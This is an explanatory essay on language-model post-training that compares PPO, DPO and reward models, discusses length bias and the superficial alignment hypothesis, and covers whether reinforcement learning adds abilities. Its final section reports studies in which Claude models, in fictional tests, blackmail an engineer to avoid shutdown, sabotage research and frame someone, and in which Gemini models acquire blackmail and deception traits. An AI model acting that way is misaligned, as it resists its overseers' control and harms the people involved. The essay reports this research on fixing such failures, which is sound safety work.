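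A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although in theory it should have restored some variety. For brainstorming or fiction, some users might reasonably prefer the SFT model even if its typical answer is worse.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from best-of-16 sampling on tests with longer answers grew from 5.8 to 10.3 points, so the larger model was much better at choosing among answers. But the average across all benchmarks after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and little of the larger model's advantage carried over to the policy outside math.

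### Longer answers and the judge's taste

Many of these win rates come from people or language models that rate longer answers higher. In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16's averaged 570, and PPO's averaged 637. (The paper gives PPO's figure in tokens but presumably means characters, since the models were limited to 300 tokens.) Best-of-16 does not train the policy, so its longer answers show that the reward model itself favored length.

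One test instruction was to name the five most common causes of stress. The SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. The PPO model gave a numbered list with an explanation of each cause. Some users would find the explanations helpful, but others would want only the list.

Length also affected comparisons with commercial models. When Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, people preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model's answers to text-davinci-003's slightly more often than they preferred ChatGPT's. On a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89 percent of the time and the PPO model 44 percent. The small model's apparent lead probably came more from the limit than from any real superiority.

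AlpacaFarm does not report a length-adjusted version of PPO's 10.8-point gain over SFT. If length explained about a third of the gain, as it did for the Reddit summaries, about 7 points would remain. Length could well explain more of it here, because AlpacaFarm's answers more than doubled in length, while the Reddit summaries had to fit within 48 tokens.

Tests that a program can score don't depend on a judge's taste, and their results sometimes differ from the judge's. As Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers. But they fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

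The effect of changing the reward model also depended on the benchmark. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on a mixture of datasets raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.1 to 31.6 percent. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.0 to 51.5 percent, and the overall average fell slightly.

Preference training still brought gains that a judge's taste can't explain. PPO with the smaller reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 46 to 53 percent, and the larger UltraFeedback reward model raised it to 58. The models trained with PPO were also much more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their reasoning, and on math problems this extra length can help a model get the right answer. Raghavendra and colleagues also checked final answers for their math results, so their case for buying comparisons does not rest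 entirely on GPT-4o's preferences.

### How much the reward model adds by type of task

The Tülu 2 experiments roughly separate the effects of the stages by skill. The next table shows how many points each change added, starting from the Llama 2 base model. The DPO and first PPO columns use UltraFeedback. The last column averages the difference between PPO and DPO over five datasets.

| Skill | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | PPO over DPO | PPO over DPO, five datasets |
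|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | +3.4 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +10.8 | +3.1 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Coding | +14.4 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | +23.9 | +12.7 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| Safety | +59.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | Not measured | +8.6 | +1.6 | +0.1 |

The DPO column shows what comparisons added without a separate reward model, and the PPO columns show the combined effect of adding the reward model and fresh samples. The reward model alone therefore probably added no more than the PPO figures, unless fresh samples by themselves made results worse.

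Neither comparisons nor a reward model improved factual knowledge much. Safety came almost entirely from demonstrations, though these may have included refusals shaped by earlier preference training. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points depends on one dataset, the Chatbot Arena votes, where both methods made the model less safe but PPO reduced safety less. Without that dataset, the average difference is slightly negative.

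Comparisons helped most with truthfulness and following instructions, but a separate reward model did not reliably improve these qualities further. On average, PPO was worse than DPO for truthfulness, although it was better with UltraFeedback, the dataset that produced the best models. Developers who care mainly about these qualities may get most of the improvement by choosing better comparisons and using DPO.

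PPO had a more consistent advantage in coding and reasoning, but usually of only a few points. The improvement in math could be much larger when the reward model was large and the training prompts resembled the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy rose from the SFT model's 46 percent to 62 percent. Smaller reward models produced smaller gains from such prompts. DPO could not have achieved this gain from the same data, because the extra prompts had no comparisons attached.

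These increments also vary with the base model. Ivison and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3 8B, and PPO again averaged higher than DPO (64.9 versus 64.1), although one sentence in their paper reverses the order. DPO lowered the reasoning score by 2.4 points relative to SFT, and PPO with a reward model of the same size recovered only a third of that loss. But PPO scored 5.6 points higher than DPO on instruction following, a much larger gap than with Llama 2. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which the ranking of post-training methods changed with model size, so these figures may not hold for the largest current models.

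The reward model's contribution is hardest to measure for open-ended answers. In AlpacaFarm, the reward model and PPO together raised the human win rate from 44 to 55 percent, but an unknown part of that gain came from longer answers, and DPO achieved the same simulated win rate as PPO. The evidence that a separate reward model helps is strongest for Reddit summaries, where Swamy and colleagues' reward model clearly improved on DPO without any new human judgments.

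## Whether post-training adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach

In the Tülu 2 experiments, PPO with a large reward model raised accuracy on grade-school math from 46 to 62 percent. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, predicts mostly gains in reliability. Either change would raise accuracy, so researchers have looked for other tests to distinguish them.

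### More fine-tuning examples

The LIMA study judged its model mainly by which responses people preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tasks with correct answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with up to about 10,000 examples per task. The tasks were school math, questions that require combining several facts, coding, and following precise instructions.

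If fine-tuning taught only a format, scores should have leveled off after a small number of examples. Instead they kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that the researchers fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, every tenfold increase in examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The curve must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100 percent, but the researchers found no early plateau.

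They also had GPT-4o sort Llama 3's wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped declining after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning mistakes kept declining.

In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. On the GSM8K math test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the math copy got 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84 percent of the time and the math copy's less than 1 percent. GPT-4o apparently gave more weight to a conversational style than to a correct answer. Win rates like those in the LIMA study are therefore weak evidence about skills such as math.

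Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that post-training can help a model use facts it never saw in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, and report that a copy post-trained on multi-step questions learned and used the news better than the base model did. But before either model had seen the news, the post-trained copy already answered 32 percent of the direct questions correctly, compared with 8 percent for the base model, so some of its advantage must have come from better guessing or better use of what it already knew.

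These results refute the idea that a handful of examples is enough for every skill. They don't show that the reasoning was new, because a model that already reasons correctly one time in five could also improve steadily by learning to do so more often. Pretraining also mattered throughout, since the curves for different base models didn't cross and the better base model stayed better when trained on the same amount of data.

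### Changing only the output layer

A language model passes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this structure to separate shallow changes from deep ones. They froze everything in a base model except the output layer, then trained that layer to match the token probabilities of the chat version. The adapted model could choose different words, but it still processed the text as the base model did.

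The table shows results for two sizes of Llama 2. The math scores are percentages of answers that were correct, and the truthfulness scores are percentages of answers that were both true and informative.

| Test | Base model | Base model with adapted output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Math, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Truthfulness, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
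| Truthfulness, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

On average, the output layer alone recovered 58 percent of the chat versions' gain in math and 78 percent of their gain in truthfulness. On tests of toxic and harmful responses, it recovered the whole gain.

On one math problem, adapting the output layer got the model to work through the steps but not to reach the right answer. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the adapted output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but then gave their sum as $894. The chat version wrote similar steps and got the right total, $694.

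Starting an answer in a different style improved the reasoning that followed because the model then had its own intermediate steps to work from. The base model could already multiply, and the new style led it to do so. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap reflects deeper changes in how the chat model combines information. That is plausible, but they define "superficial" as whatever the output layer can learn, and other definitions would count different changes as superficial.

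### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on any particular part of the network. They start with a task, such as school math problems, and a rule for scoring answers. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score:

C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

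C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use model θ

A program that solves school math problems without a model would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained model, it needs only whatever gets the model to do these things. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The researchers measured how scores rise with program length, rather than setting a cutoff for "short" or for a good enough score.

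Nobody can compute the shortest program for a task, because there is no general way to rule out a shorter one. So the researchers wrote many working programs and recorded the length and score of each. Each program was a Python script plus any data it needed. The model and standard software libraries didn't count toward its length. Some programs put examples in a prompt. Others fine-tuned the model on training examples they contained, or loaded a small set of extra parameters that the researchers had trained in advance.

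To keep stored text short, the researchers compressed it with the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Text with high probability under the model therefore adds very little to the program's length.

Without help, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2 percent. Most of those bits were ordinary code (3,704 for the prompting script or 2,832 for the fine-tuning script), which leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes, for examples or instructions. The model can't have learned arithmetic from so little information.

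Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, from 22.6 to 34.4. But the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as writing only in lowercase. That is five times as many bits as it needed for its best math score. This result fits poorly with the view that post-training mainly teaches format, since IFEval's instructions are largely about format.

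### What post-training did to program length

The same method can show how the stages of training differ. For Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best program scored 1.1 percent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6 percent, but the program that reached it was 5 million bits long, or about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little to the score, because the model already performed well with hardly any help. By this measure, post-training made it easy to get the high scores that pretraining had made possible.

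Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3, a smaller open model, went from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in math and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent in following instructions. None of the researchers' programs had gotten scores that high from the pretrained model. The summary that post-training only makes existing abilities easier to reach therefore doesn't explain part of their own results, unless there are much better programs that nobody has found.

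Such programs may well exist, because every length in the study is only an upper bound. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best math score with a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of its 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was apparently a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The training data for that copy takes up only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

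A more serious problem for the comparison between stages is that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The post-trained models had already learned from much the same examples that the programs supplied to the pretrained ones, which may explain some of the drop in program length. The comparison also seems to include more than is usually meant by post-training, since SmolLM3's developers trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens between its main pretraining stage and post-training.

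The definition helps reconcile the earlier results. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4 percent on GSM8K, and much longer programs barely improved the score. A model can therefore become fairly good at a task with very little information but need much more to become excellent.

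They reply to Chen and colleagues that an output layer is a poor place to look for small changes because it has so many parameters. For Olmo3-7B, training only the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did. Some of the math gain that Chen and colleagues counted as deep might therefore require only a short program.

Program length, however, measures information, not computation. A short program can run for a long time, just as the 2017 robot policies needed few human judgments but a lot of practice. A few lines of code that have a language model practice on problems and check its answers would count as a short program even if the practice taught the model something entirely new. Whether practice does teach language models new things is a separate dispute about reinforcement learning.

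### Counting the problems a model can solve

Most of this dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The results don't measure what a learned reward model adds, but they give a rough upper limit for it on such tasks, because a reliable checker avoids overoptimization.

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

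pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Pass@1 is just the ordinary accuracy, 20 percent.

The measure shows how reliable a model is when k = 1, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is large. The ranking of two models can reverse as k increases. In this invented example, training makes a model much better at problem A and much worse at problem B.

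| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.01% | 48% | 51% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer. But with a hundred attempts each, the base model will usually solve both problems, and the trained model will almost never solve B.

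Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For math, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models did this even though their prompts included no example solutions and their answers were often badly formatted.

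The base models also already gave the trained models' solutions fairly high probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models find good solutions more often without giving them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger model, let models solve problems that their base versions couldn't. Post-training can therefore add abilities, though in distillation they come from another model.

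### Lucky answers and missing rewards

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 percent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this stricter measure, trained models did better than base models at every value of k, the number of attempts.

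Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning on the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5 percent of the time, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, but the AIME sample is far too small to settle the disagreement. The researchers found the same crossover in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. But their coding models had already been through other post-training, so that result is not about base models.

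*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a simple reason why standard training should struggle to teach a model to solve problems it rarely or never solves already. The model learns from the difference between its correct and incorrect attempts, so if it never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward and it learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1 percent chance of solving it in 8 attempts during training. The paper reports more consistent gains at 256 attempts when training presents problems in a planned order and a teacher model gives a little guidance, although the teacher may account for some of those gains.

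### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The clearest signs of new abilities come from agents. An agent works in several steps, such as searching for a document and then using what it finds to choose the next search. A model can therefore combine familiar steps into a plan that it would almost never have completed by chance.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained one 81. A copy trained to imitate expert demonstrations on the same training questions solved 73.

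The gain of 4 is uncertain. The trained model solved 5 questions that the original didn't and failed 1 that the original solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. On math problems, which weren't part of the training, the model gained 3 and lost 3, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning model solved 9 questions that the imitation model didn't, and missed only 1 that the imitation model solved. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning adds to earlier post-training.

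Zhai and colleagues describe the improvement as a change in how often the agent uses strategies it already had, particularly ones that lead it to make good use of the text it finds. They still call the result a new capability, because the agent solves questions that it previously failed in all 64 attempts. Both descriptions could be right, because making each step more reliable can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model will finish about 35 percent of the time.

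Longer training strengthens the case that post-training adds abilities. *KARL* (2026) describes using repeated rounds of reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air as an agent that searches for and combines information. After three rounds, the agent's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of sixteen, and the agent solved some training problems that the original model had failed. But sixteen attempts is few for this comparison, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed more than a hundred to catch up with the trained ones.

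*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) covers a wider range of cases, with three reinforcement learning algorithms, several models, and tasks that included coding and a grid-based game. Across these cases, the trained agents continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew. As in other agent studies, some of the starting models had already been through post-training.

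The older pattern still appears in work on single answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" what a model can do and does not expand it. If the test had 30 problems, the 64-attempt score fell by one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

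Together, these studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on single-answer problems mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, while training agents over many steps can let them solve new tasks. Most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading ones, so we can infer little from it about what the largest laboratories' longest training runs can add. If a model gains few new abilities from a reward that is nearly always correct, it is unlikely to gain many more on the same problems from RLHF, where the reward model makes mistakes.

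### What a model tends to do

Much of post-training is meant to change a model's dispositions (what it tends to do when it could do several things) rather than add abilities. A base model can already write both a threat and a polite refusal, and training is supposed to make the refusal far more likely than the threat.

Pass@k is the wrong measure for training a model to behave well. One success in 100 attempts is enough to show that a model has an ability, but one case of blackmail in 100 is a serious failure. The main purpose of such training is therefore to make good behavior more reliable, and the hard part is getting it to carry over to situations the training didn't include.

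Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case where safety training had failed to carry over to a new setting. In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary RLHF conversations, without the tools available in the tests. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, the models relied on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

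They then tried several ways to fix the problem. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
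| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the reasons for the behavior worked much better. Conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice were the most efficient, although they looked least like the tests. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas similar to the tests had not helped much.

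The researchers also tried choosing the examples of good behavior with a reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training, but this worked even worse than the 15 percent result in the table. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, had not learned what good behavior looks like in these situations. Its scores were useful for familiar kinds of conversation but not for a new kind of problem.

Another approach made post-training more like pretraining. The researchers trained a base model to predict documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few if any of the documents described anything like the test. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. If the model learned its bad expectations from pretraining text, more text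 of the same kind could plausibly change them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that other fixes can also generalize. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, these problems had established tests, which made the agents' job much easier than if they had needed to anticipate the failures.

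Dispositions can also spread unintentionally. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced several odd traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, to supervised fine-tuning. These two traits came largely from the model that had written the training responses. Removing the examples that showed a trait often failed to remove the trait. Having a different model write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not.

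Later training can also undo a disposition. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports that further fine-tuning readily reverses safety training, but that the model then relearns the safe behavior faster than it first learned it. Some effect of the first training evidently remains even when the model's behavior no longer shows it. When the researchers in the Llama 2 experiments attached their output layer to a model that had lost the effect of its safety training, the layer restored 88 percent of that effect, which suggests that this kind of safety was a fairly shallow change.

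Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience than Kutasov and colleagues gave seven months earlier. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data before they found ones that generalized well. Their most obvious attempt, training on examples of the right behavior, left about two thirds of the misbehavior in place.
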